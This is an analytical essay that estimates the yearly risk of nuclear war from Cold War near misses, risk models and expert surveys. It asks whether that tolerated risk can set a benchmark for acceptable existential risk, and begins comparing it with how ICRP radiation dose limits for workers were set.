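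None of these men knew how many nuclear weapons the Soviet forces had near Cuba. On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Scouras (2021) writes in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to surface instead. But Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, also cite an account in which Arkhipov merely helped to calm Savitsky and the submarine never came close to firing. Hellman thinks a probability of around 25% is reasonable for this incident if the more alarming reports are correct, because one of the two officers wanted to use the torpedo. That figure is far too high if the submarine never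 came close to firing.

The Soviet Union had also sent short-range nuclear weapons to Cuba to repel an invasion, which most of Kennedy's advisers favoured at first. McNamara later said that American troops "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire", but Soviet leaders had considered letting their commander in Cuba use the weapons against a landing and then sent him an order forbidding it. Soviet forces did not always obey orders, however, and on 27 October a crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without the required permission.

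These discoveries do not settle who was right. Scouras (2019) points out in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that Kennedy and Bundy may already have allowed for unknown dangers of this kind, so better information might not have changed their estimates. He thinks one could argue for either figure.

The benchmark depends heavily on which estimate is used. If the Cuban crisis was the only serious danger in about 45 years of Cold War, Kennedy's range gives an average risk of 0.9% to 1.5% a year, and Bundy's figure gives 0.02%.

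### The satellite alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite wrongly indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and the Soviet Union did not respond. Relations were unusually bad because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, provide a way to judge how serious this was. In the American system, a warning passes through up to three conferences before anyone can order a launch:

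- In a Missile Display Conference, operators check a warning from one type of sensor.
- In a Threat Assessment Conference, they assess a warning that a second type of sensor has confirmed, for example when radar supports a satellite.
- In a Missile Attack Conference, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch before the attack arrives.

Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 Missile Display Conferences and at most two Threat Assessment Conferences a year. It is not known to have ever held a Missile Attack Conference over a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues rank the 1983 alarm as roughly equal to a Threat Assessment Conference that did not escalate. They know of only one false alarm that led a national leader to consider an immediate launch. It happened in 1995, after the Cold War, when Russian operators thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be a missile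 from an American submarine.

So the 1983 warning could have started a war only if Soviet officers had passed it to their leaders, and the leaders had believed it and ordered a launch. These safeguards are weaker in a crisis. American officers gave as much weight to intelligence about Soviet intentions as to satellites or radar, so in a tense period a warning from one type of sensor could be enough. A missile from a nearby submarine might leave almost no time to check. A false alarm that is fairly safe in a calm year could therefore be very dangerous during a crisis like the one over Cuba.

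### What a near miss can show

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. An observer learns little about how the coin is weighted from a long run of tails, but learns more by noticing that it sometimes teeters on its edge before falling. Hellman thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was such a case.

His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crashes until 2000, when a tyre burst, a fragment pierced a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners', and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. Engineers could have seen the danger by studying how often the early steps of the accident happened.

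The comparison works less well for the later steps. Engineers could use data on leaks in other aircraft to estimate the chance of a fire, but nobody has comparable data on leaders who must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Hellman suggests using war games and failures of deterrence before 1945, though players in a war game know that nobody will die and may decide differently as a result.

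Discovering more near misses should raise our estimate of how often dangerous situations arise, but lower our estimate of how likely each one was to end in war. The 1983 alarm shows that satellites could give a dangerous false warning, but also that an officer caught one. Suppose historians found 100 such alarms, all of which ended peacefully. If each had carried a 5% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about 0.6%, so the peaceful outcomes would suggest a lower risk per alarm.

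A list of incidents does not by itself yield a probability. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents and described 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, but declined to calculate the total risk. They would have needed to know how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that. One study they cite argues that many incidents came quite close, and another that none since the Second World War did.

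### Hellman's accident chain

In 2008 Hellman tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war by one route, another crisis over Cuba. He divided the route into four steps and multiplied their probabilities. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (Blackman 2009) reports the first three steps, and Hellman's handout explains all four.

| Step | Basis | Probability | Yearly risk of getting this far |
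| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 3 events in 50 years | 6% a year | 6% |
| The event grows into a major crisis | 1 of the 3 events | 33% | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Statements by participants in 1962 | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| The use of a weapon leads to full-scale war | Hellman's judgement | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis.

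Splitting this part of the chain into two steps does not change the estimate, because the number of starting events cancels out (3/50 × 1/3 = 1/50). Hellman would still have reached 2% a year if he had counted ten starting events. The 2% comes from one crisis in 50 years, which is very little evidence about a rate. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 11% a year.

Hellman noted that the participants' estimates for the use of a nuclear weapon ranged from 1% to 50%. He raised the lower end to 10% because Bundy and Dillon had not known about the torpedoes or the battlefield weapons. If he had used Bundy's 1% for this step, the final range would have been 0.002% to 0.01% a year.

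There is no historical case of the step from one weapon to full-scale war. Hellman again chose 10% to 50%, partly to avoid seeming alarmist. If Kennedy's odds were for full-scale nuclear war, this step would be unnecessary and the risk would be 0.2% to 1% a year.

Hellman's final range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year amounts to a risk of 2% to 39% over a century. He called it a lower bound because it leaves out crises that do not involve Cuba, such as one over Berlin. That holds if his figures for Cuba are sound, but if he overestimated the probabilities of the later steps, the true risk from all causes could be below his range.

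### War by mistake

Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk of inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. They left out deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches. Their model combines the rate of false alarms with the chance that each alarm reaches a leader and the chance that the leader responds by launching. They ran it 10,000 times with different plausible values for each input.

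| When a false alarm could lead to war | Average yearly risk | Median yearly risk | 90% of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In calm periods and in crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| Only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

The average is higher than the median because a minority of runs produced very high risks. Crises account for about half of the risk in the first row, although under the paper's assumptions each lasts only 13 to 30 days and the two countries spend about 0.16% of the time in one.

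The median of 0.9% is close to Hellman's later estimate of about 1% a year for all causes of nuclear war, but the two estimates are not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their probability of a crisis from Hellman. Both calculations therefore rely heavily on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Barrett and colleagues also applied American false alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 to both countries and to later decades, because the United States stopped publishing the figures in the mid-1980s.

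The chance that a leader would launch on a warning alone is even harder to estimate, because no leader has ever done so. For probabilities like this one, the researchers started by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated on the cases that had ended safely. After *n* safe cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), so one safe case gives 1 in 3 and ten give 1 in 12. With so few cases, the result mostly reflects the starting assumption. A researcher who started out thinking leaders would almost never launch on a warning alone would get a much lower risk.

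Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated some inputs, while leaving out some routes to war lowers their estimates. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges than to any single figure. The ranges are very wide, with the upper end of the first 350 times its lower end.

Hellman had called on scientific bodies to do such work on a larger scale. According to Scouras, Hellman's proposal eventually led Congress to require a study, which the National Academies published as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The study examined methods for estimating the risk, which experts were still working out fifteen years after Hellman's paper. Over seven months, its committee held classified meetings to learn which methods people were using to assess parts of the risk and how the results had shaped strategy and policy.

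### What decades without nuclear war exclude

The years without nuclear war limit how high the risk could plausibly be, just as humanity's survival limits how high the natural extinction rate could plausibly be, but the record is much shorter. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955. The table shows the probability of avoiding nuclear war from then until the end of the Cold War in 1991, and until 2026, at different constant yearly risks.

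| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of no war, 1955–1991 | Chance of no war, 1955–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | 0.06% |
| 3% | 33% | 12% |
| 1% | 70% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year but does little to distinguish between the lower rates. At the 95% confidence level, the Cold War years alone exclude an average risk above 8% a year, and the whole period excludes one above about 4%. Barrett and colleagues did the same check on their model using the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and also got an upper limit of 8%.

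The absence of nuclear war is even weaker evidence against a risk concentrated in a single crisis. If Kennedy was right that the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even, the world still had at least an even chance of avoiding it.

In 2020 Hellman made a simpler argument that did not use his chain. A risk of 10% a year is almost surely too high, because the world would have had less than a 1 in 500 chance of surviving 60 years. A risk of 0.1% seems too low to him, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before they failed. That leaves about 1%, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. The absence of nuclear war supports his upper limit but not his lower one. It fits a risk of 0.1% very well, so Hellman has to rely on his interpretation of the near misses to reject that figure.

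Hellman has also stopped treating the risk as constant. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and once a year during the war. With a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk would have risen from about 1% to 17%.

Survivorship bias, which is also the objection to learning from humanity's long past, could weaken even the upper limit. Hellman raises a related worry in a footnote, saying that 10% a year might need to be reconsidered if McNamara was right that the world had avoided nuclear war by luck.

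How much this matters depends on how likely a nuclear war would be to leave nobody behind. Take Hellman's case of 10% a year for 60 years, and count only the histories in which somebody is left to look back. If half of all nuclear wars would kill everyone, the chance of finding a peaceful record rises from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 280, which is still very low. It reaches 15% if 99% of nuclear wars would kill everyone, and 100% only if all of them would. The peaceful record is therefore good evidence against very high risks unless nuclear war almost always means extinction. (On Thomas's view, which rejects such corrections altogether, the original 1 in 560 stands.)

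### What experts and forecasters say

Surveys are the other main source of figures. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The paper also reviewed earlier surveys and converted most of their results to yearly rates. The yearly figures in the last two rows below come from a similar conversion of the 2024 results.

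| Survey | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by 10% by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
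| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Much of the variation between estimates comes from differences in the questions. The 2005 survey, by Senator Richard Lugar's office, covered any attack involving a nuclear explosion, and most respondents expected terrorists to be responsible. Its high figure is therefore weak evidence about the risk of war between states.

But experts also disagree when they answer the same question. According to Scouras, answers to the 2005 question ranged from 0 to 100%, and only 18 of the 79 respondents gave answers in the most common range, 1% to 9%. No attack occurred in the ten years, so anyone who said 100% was wrong, but this does not show whether 20% was a good estimate.

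More discussion may not help much. The 2022 forecasts come from a tournament that asked participants to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had changed the other group's forecasts much.

Superforecasters have earned some trust on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear wars. Their estimate of 0.05% a year is also for the coming decades, and the Cold War may have been more dangerous. The experts in 2024 thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, which suggests that forecasts depend heavily on relations at the time.

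### From nuclear war to extinction

All of these figures are probabilities of nuclear war. Comparisons with the Cold War often use them without multiplying by the chance that such a war would be an existential catastrophe.

Nuclear winter is the main way a nuclear war might kill everyone. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight, and the cold could ruin harvests around the world. The resulting famine could kill people far from any target. Hellman cites studies in which even a war between India and Pakistan, with about 300 nuclear weapons between them, might kill up to a billion people.

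Scouras denies that any of this makes nuclear war an existential risk, writing that there is "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth". He notes that earlier fears of extinction from nuclear weapons, first from a burning atmosphere, then fallout, then damage to the ozone layer, faded as scientists learned more. He says few scientists seem to think nuclear winter would cause extinction, and suspects that some campaigners exaggerate the danger to win support for disarmament.

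Barrett and colleagues take the possibility more seriously. They write that a war that used a large part of the American and Russian arsenals could cut food production for years, which might lead to the collapse of civilisation and even to human extinction. They do not estimate how likely this is.

The failed predictions are a fair reason for scepticism, but Scouras's certainty is hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper. He calls the effects of nuclear winter highly uncertain and says researchers can estimate only a lower bound on the consequences of nuclear war, which might be significantly worse. A lower bound cannot rule out the worst case. His argument is also mainly about survival, which is a separate question from recovery. He accepts that a nuclear war might kill billions of people and set civilisation back by centuries, and researchers disagree about whether the survivors would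 fully recover.

A reader who is unsure can weight the two positions by how likely each is to be right. For example, a 90% chance that Scouras is right and a 10% chance that one nuclear war in ten would cause an existential catastrophe give a 1% probability of existential catastrophe in the event of a nuclear war. The table shows the benchmark for this value and two others, all of which are illustrations rather than estimates from the literature.

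| Yearly risk of nuclear war | If 10% of wars are existential | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (Hellman's later estimate) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5% (top of Hellman's chain) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.05% (superforecasters, 2024) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.02% (bottom of Hellman's chain) | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |

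The existential risk given a war should also match the kind of war. A war that kills 10 million people, as in the 2024 survey, is much less likely to end in extinction than the full-scale war in Hellman's chain, so the superforecasters' row should be read further to the right than his. Arsenal size matters too, since the superpowers had far more weapons late in the Cold War than in 1962.

Treating a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war as a 1% yearly risk of extinction would mean accepting about a 63% chance of extinction per century. If only one nuclear war in a hundred would be an existential catastrophe, the same benchmark would mean accepting about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per century. If Scouras is right, nuclear weapons posed no extinction risk during the Cold War, so the period cannot serve as a benchmark for acceptable extinction risk.

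Most of the figures in the table are still higher than the natural risk. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, then even if only one such war in 10,000 caused an existential catastrophe, the existential risk from nuclear weapons would match Ord's total of about 1 in 1 million a year for asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars.

Counting expected deaths avoids the question of extinction and gives a much looser benchmark. Hellman thinks a full-scale nuclear war would probably kill more than a billion people. A 1% yearly chance of such a war therefore means at least 10 million expected deaths a year. A 1-in-800 yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today would also give 10 million. Scouras considers multiplying probability by deaths inappropriate for nuclear war, because it hides the difference between a likely small disaster and an unlikely vast one. It also hides whether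 anyone survives, which matters for an existential benchmark.

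## Cold War risk as a standard: arguments for and against

Governments on both sides of the Cold War relied on nuclear deterrence for about four decades, and voters in the Western democracies kept electing leaders who supported it. One could infer that these societies accepted the risk of nuclear war in exchange for security. By that standard, a new activity with a similar risk would be acceptable if it offered a similar benefit.

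This benchmark would set a very loose limit. If the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year and one such war in a hundred would be an existential catastrophe, it permits a yearly existential risk of 1 in 10,000. That is 100,000 times the asteroid test's limit of 1 in a billion.

### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone defends this benchmark in print. Defenders of deterrence usually argue that keeping the weapons was right, not that the same risk would be acceptable elsewhere.

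Many supporters of nuclear deterrence think the risk was small. James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, said in 2009 that the country would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity", and Hellman takes this to mean that Schlesinger found the risk acceptable. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, notes that the prominent strategists Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman treat the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as evidence that deterrence is reliable. Someone who supports deterrence because it seems reliable has not agreed to a risk of 1% a year.

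In the Oman Observer's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye writes that we owe future generations "equal chances of survival", but that this does not require zero risk. He adds that our acceptance of deterrence "must be conditional".

The theologian Paul Ramsey once compared nuclear deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers so that people would drive more carefully. *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine*, an article in the Diplomatic Courier, replies that people living under deterrence do not feel the anxiety one would expect in Ramsey's scenario, and takes this as support for "just deterrence", an extension of just war theory. But people may also be calm because they do not know about a danger or have stopped thinking about it.

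More writers use this history as a warning. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2018) puts the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, or about 1% a year, and calls this "unacceptably high". Joan Rohlfing answered Nye in *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023). According to the *Introduction* to their exchange, she argues that we owe future generations a strategy whose failure would not threaten to end humanity.

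### The case for the benchmark

Unlike the natural benchmark, the Cold War offers an example of a catastrophic risk that people ran for the sake of a benefit. They created the danger themselves, understood it in outline and maintained it for decades. Governments said they did so to deter a Soviet attack and prevent another world war. Climate change is perhaps the only comparable case, but for much of the twentieth century few people saw burning fossil fuels as a threat to civilisation.

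The benefit of deterrence may have been very large. Rendall reports that wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in the modern era. None has occurred since 1945, though this could be chance. Suppose deterrence prevents two such wars a century but carries a 1% yearly risk of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. The expected toll of nuclear war is then about a billion deaths per century, so deterrence saves lives on average only if each war it prevents would have killed more than 500 million. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the threshold falls to 50 million, roughly the scale of the Second World War.

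A higher Cold War risk would set a looser benchmark for today, but it would also be harder to argue that people were right to run it.

### What people knew

People can only accept a risk they know about. Hellman searched the literature and consulted experts before his 2008 paper, but found no earlier estimate of how often deterrence would fail. He asks how anyone could reject alternatives as too risky without knowing the risk of the existing policy.

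Governments also kept details of the risk secret, or did not know them. Sorensen published Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war three years after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Americans learned about the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in 1992 and the nuclear torpedoes in 2002, so nobody in the West could have agreed to those particular dangers at the time.

The public knew about the general danger, however. *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes, describes the air-raid drills, warning sirens and survival films that officials made part of ordinary life, and Kennedy went on television in May 1961 to call for a national shelter programme. Nye recalls in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that the English writer C. P. Snow had warned that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". A month before the Cuban crisis, Gallup found that 50% of Americans thought an attempt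 to overthrow Castro by force would probably lead to all-out war with the Soviet Union.

By the 1980s many people thought the risk was high. Rendall cites the psychologist Susan Fiske, who combined Americans' estimates of how likely nuclear war was and how likely it was to kill them, and got about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. If respondents were thinking of the next 40 years, that is about 1% a year, the same as Hellman's later estimate for nuclear war. So it is hard to argue that the public of the 1980s tolerated deterrence only because it underestimated the danger.

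But such answers may not reflect what people think when nobody is asking. Rendall mentions recent research in which 80% of Europeans at least partly agreed that the prospect of nuclear war frightened them, yet 39% at least partly agreed that they had never seriously worried about it. *Not Many Worry About War*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported on a 1954 poll of 6,500 Americans in which an overwhelming majority worried only about personal problems.

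Hellman (2011), by contrast, thinks in *How risky is nuclear optimism?* that society's resistance to even minor changes in nuclear policy shows that it "sees little or no risk". If he is right, society has accepted a risk it believes to be close to zero, so the benchmark should be close to zero too, whatever the true risk was.

### Rees on the gamble

The cosmologist Martin Rees offers a third explanation in his foreword to Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote that people fret about carcinogens in food and one-in-a-million train crashes, but that most were "in denial" about the far greater risk of dying in a nuclear war. If he is right, people's behaviour is poor evidence of what they would have chosen after thinking it through.

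Rees joined student demonstrations during the Cuban crisis. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), he wrote that he and the others would have been "paralytically scared" had they known how close the world was to catastrophe. He thought the public had been "dragooned" into a game of Russian roulette, and wondered what odds most Europeans would have accepted if asked for their informed consent.

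Rees said he would have refused the gamble at odds of one in three, or even one in six, because losing it would have meant hundreds of millions of deaths and the ruin of Europe's cities. He would have refused even if the alternative had been a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe. A one-in-six chance over 45 years is about 0.4% a year, so if Rees meant the Cold War as a whole, he would have rejected a risk of 1% a year. He did not say whether he would have accepted 0.1%. He was also describing a war that many people would survive, so he would presumably have set a lower limit for extinction.

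A British poll from the Berlin crisis hints at what others might have said. According to Time, 31% of respondents would rather be "Red than dead", 21% preferred nuclear war to communist rule, and 48% refused to answer. But the question, which Time called "loaded", offered a choice between two certain outcomes, whereas deterrence was a gamble. Someone who thinks nuclear war is ten times worse than communist rule would choose to be Red, yet could reasonably accept a 1% chance of war to avoid a 20% chance of communist rule.

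Rees accepts that deterrence worked, but denies that this made it wise. Someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet will probably survive, but playing is still foolish unless the stakes are extraordinarily high. A defender could answer that four decades of peace are like many pulls of the trigger, so the annual risk must have been low. This is fair, but the peaceful record rules out only very high risks. Rendall points out that NASA officials grew less worried about small flaws in the space shuttle after many successful flights, until *Challenger* was lost.

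### A risk nobody could end alone

People may put up with a danger because they see no way to remove it. In a 1980s survey at the University of New Hampshire, 44% of students put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or more. More than half took part in social or political causes, but only 12% worked on issues directly related to the arms race. Rendall thinks a sense of powerlessness may explain much of this inaction. In a 1987 survey, Britons believed that their country was not responsible for the risk of nuclear war and could do nothing to remove it. When other researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future.

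A British study from the period found that many people expected nuclear war eventually but still saw deterrence as "apparently the best option currently on offer" for keeping the peace as long as possible. They accepted deterrence only as better than the alternatives they thought they had. As Fischhoff and his colleagues argued, people accept options rather than risks, so the same people might not accept an equal risk from an activity they could cancel.

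The fact that governments kept their nuclear weapons during the Cold War does not necessarily show that they found the risk acceptable. Suppose that Washington and Moscow would both have preferred to disarm together, but each feared disarming alone more than anything else. If neither trusted the other, both would keep their weapons even if both found the risk intolerable. Two governments that were content with the risk would behave the same way.

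One reply is that the superpowers could have ended the risk together. Rendall argues that disarmament would be feasible under an international government with the power to enforce it, and that states have put their sovereignty first. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he writes that leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy after 1945, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, governments had built so much around the weapons that removing them had become difficult and costly. So governments did make a choice, but before they agreed on how dangerous the weapons were, and later generations inherited the result.

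Deterrence also differs from most risky activities because it depends on the danger. Scouras asks whether we really want to reduce the risk of nuclear war, since the fear of war is supposed to keep the peace. A government that made nuclear war impossible would lose its deterrent, whereas a laboratory loses nothing when it makes an experiment safer. People who accepted some risk because deterrence requires it have not agreed to risks that are only a side effect of an activity.

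### Countries and generations with no say

Most of the people exposed to the risk had no vote on it. The Soviet Union did not hold free elections, and citizens of neutral countries could not vote on either superpower's weapons. Rees points out that a nuclear war would have devastated countries far beyond those that faced a direct threat.

Defenders could argue that people in Sweden or India also benefited if deterrence prevented a third world war. That may be true, but a surgeon who operates without consent is not excused because the patient stood to benefit. A better defence is that countries impose small risks on their neighbours all the time, for example through pollution, and that a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid almost everything. This defence works for small risks, but it does not show that a risk as large as that of nuclear war was small enough to impose on people without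 their consent.

The problem is serious for the benchmark because any extinction risk falls on the whole world. Whatever risk American or British voters accepted for themselves, most of the people exposed to a new extinction risk would be in the Swede's position.

Future generations had no say either. Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the present generation enjoys the security while later ones bear much of the expected harm. If deterrence fails at a rate of 0.1% a year, there is only a 4% chance that it fails within 40 years, so someone with 40 years to live will probably enjoy the benefits and die before the war. At 1% a year, the chance is 33%. A low yearly risk therefore makes deterrence more attractive to the people who choose it, while leaving nearly all of the danger to later generations.

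Nye's condition of equal chances of survival is hard to meet if the risk never falls. At 1% a year, people born a century from now have only a 37% chance of inheriting a world that has avoided nuclear war. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every 25 years, the total chance of war would be about 39%, however long deterrence lasted. If it started at 0.1%, the total would be about 5%. Hellman suggests that the highest acceptable probability might have to decrease over time.

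The benefits may also be too brief to justify a permanent loss. Some defenders of deterrence say it protected people from tyranny. Rendall answers that Soviet rule over the United States might have lasted a few decades, whereas the effects of a nuclear war could be permanent. He compares the superpowers to Athens and Sparta risking much of the planet to deter a war between themselves.

### Hellman's nuclear power plants

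The societies that relied on deterrence set much stricter limits for other dangers. According to Hellman, a modern nuclear power plant has less than a 1-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per year. His 2008 estimate for deterrence, 0.02% to 0.5% a year, is therefore like surrounding your home with 200 to 5,000 such plants. At 1% a year, it would be 10,000. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, he also compares the 1% risk to skydiving three times a day, with the whole world at risk.

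In the same handout, Hellman guesses that the vast majority of people would not accept a yearly risk of nuclear war above 1 in 10,000. The table compares this and the other limits he has discussed with the low end of his 2008 range and with his later estimate.

| Limit | Highest yearly probability | How far 0.02% exceeds it | How far 1% exceeds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hellman's guess at what most people would accept | 1 in 10,000 | 2 times | 100 times |
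| The Army's comparison with natural disasters | 1 in 200,000 | 40 times | 2,000 times |
| A modern nuclear power plant | 1 in 1 million | 200 times | 10,000 times |
| Hellman's figure for an extinction-level asteroid | 1 in 100 million | 20,000 times | 1 million times |

If Bundy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis were right, deterrence could meet the first limit, because they would lower Hellman's 2008 range to between 0.002% and 0.01% a year. That would still be 20 to 100 times the risk of a power plant.

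The figure for power plants is a design goal and may be optimistic. Hellman leaves out Chernobyl because it had no containment vessel and so was not a modern design. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, his 2008 range would be equivalent to the risk from 2 to 50 plants instead of 200 to 5,000. But comparing only probabilities understates how much worse deterrence is, because a reactor accident is far less deadly than a nuclear war. Chernobyl killed just over 50 people immediately and at least thousands in total by most estimates, while Hellman assumes that a full-scale war would kill most people.

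A defender of the Cold War standard could say that security is worth more than electricity, and that a country can generate electricity in other ways. But security would have to be worth at least 10,000 times as much to justify a 1% risk on this basis, even before allowing for the larger number of deaths. The comparison shows that anyone who infers a limit from what these societies tolerated will get a very different answer depending on which risk they look at, though it cannot show which standard is right.

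### Protest and arms control

The many protesters clearly did not accept the risk. Futter and colleagues recall that preventing nuclear war was prominent in the public mind during the 1980s. But opponents of a policy can be numerous and still lose elections, so the protests show that consent was far from unanimous, not that most people objected. Protest also came and went, with a long quiet period between 1963 and 1980, even though the superpowers still had their weapons.

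Arms control is better evidence, because the governments that kept nuclear weapons also negotiated limits on them. Regulators would call a risk treated this way tolerable. If governments had considered the risk acceptable in the strict sense, they would have had no need to reduce it.

It is doubtful whether governments reduced the risk as far as was reasonable. The world's nuclear stockpile had shrunk by two-thirds by 2008, according to Stanford Magazine's *How Risky Is Deterrence?* (2008), but this followed the easing of relations between the superpowers, and 25,000 weapons remained. Nearly all the Cold War treaties have since collapsed, according to the Next Big Idea Club's *Six Minutes to End Civilization*. Rendall suspects that negotiations with ambitious goals let politicians look active without solving the problem. He notes that governments have not even taken their nuclear forces off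 high alert, a much smaller step than disarmament. A factory owner who had left a comparable precaution untried for decades would struggle to convince a safety inspector that the remaining risk was tolerable.

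## How radiation limits for workers were set

Unlike Cold War governments, radiation regulators set explicit limits, estimated how many deaths these would allow, and published their reasons. Most countries follow the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent scientific body founded in 1928. It recommends a limit of 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 mSv a year for the public. The United States still allows workers 50 mSv a year.

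### From a dose to a probability of death

The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. The sievert (Sv) adjusts this for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the exposed organs, so equal doses in sieverts carry roughly equal risks. *Dose Limits and Risk*, a training text from the Point Lepreau nuclear power station in Canada, gives the example of a worker who receives 10 millisieverts (mSv) to the whole body from gamma rays and another 50 mSv to the thyroid alone. The thyroid has a weighting of 0.05, so its 50 mSv counts as 2.5 mSv, and the worker's "effective" dose is 12.5 mSv. The average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year from all sources.

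Radiation harms people in two ways. High doses directly damage tissues such as the skin, and regulators can prevent this harm by setting limits below the threshold dose at which it begins. Radiation can also cause cancer. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but no more severe, and nobody has established a dose at which the risk is zero. A limit can only reduce the probability of cancer, so whoever sets it has to decide what probability is low enough.

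That probability is the dose multiplied by a risk coefficient. In Publication 60, adopted in 1990, ICRP put the risk of fatal cancer at 4% per sievert for workers and 5% for the whole population, which includes children. A worker who receives 20 mSv in a year has a 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008 chance, or 1 in 1,250, of eventually dying from that year's dose. At 5% per sievert, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. Publication 103, from 2007, gives coefficients of 4.1% and 5.5%, but these also include non-fatal cancers, weighted by severity. ICRP kept 5% per sievert as its round figure for fatal risk, so "about 1 in 1,000 for each year at the limit" is consistent with both publications.

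Cancers from radiation usually appear years or decades after the dose, so the risk of death from a year's exposure is not the worker's chance of dying within that year. Because these cancers appear late, they tend to shorten a life by less than a fatal accident at work does, so comparisons that count only deaths make radiation look somewhat worse than it is.

### Bomb survivors, nuclear workers and the straight line

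The coefficient comes mainly from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs since 1950. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose and compared death rates at different doses. In a passage that the NRC quotes, ICRP reports that the risk from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays, which is about 100 mSv for gamma rays. Below that dose, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

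Cancer is so common that small increases are very hard to detect. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. If 10,000 people each received 10 mSv, then at a 5% risk of death per sievert, the radiation would eventually kill about 5 of them. About 2,000 would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could move that number up or down by 40. Even if researchers knew the normal death rate exactly, they would need to study about 2.6 million people at this dose before the extra deaths reached twice the typical chance variation. At 100 mSv, they would need only about 26,000.

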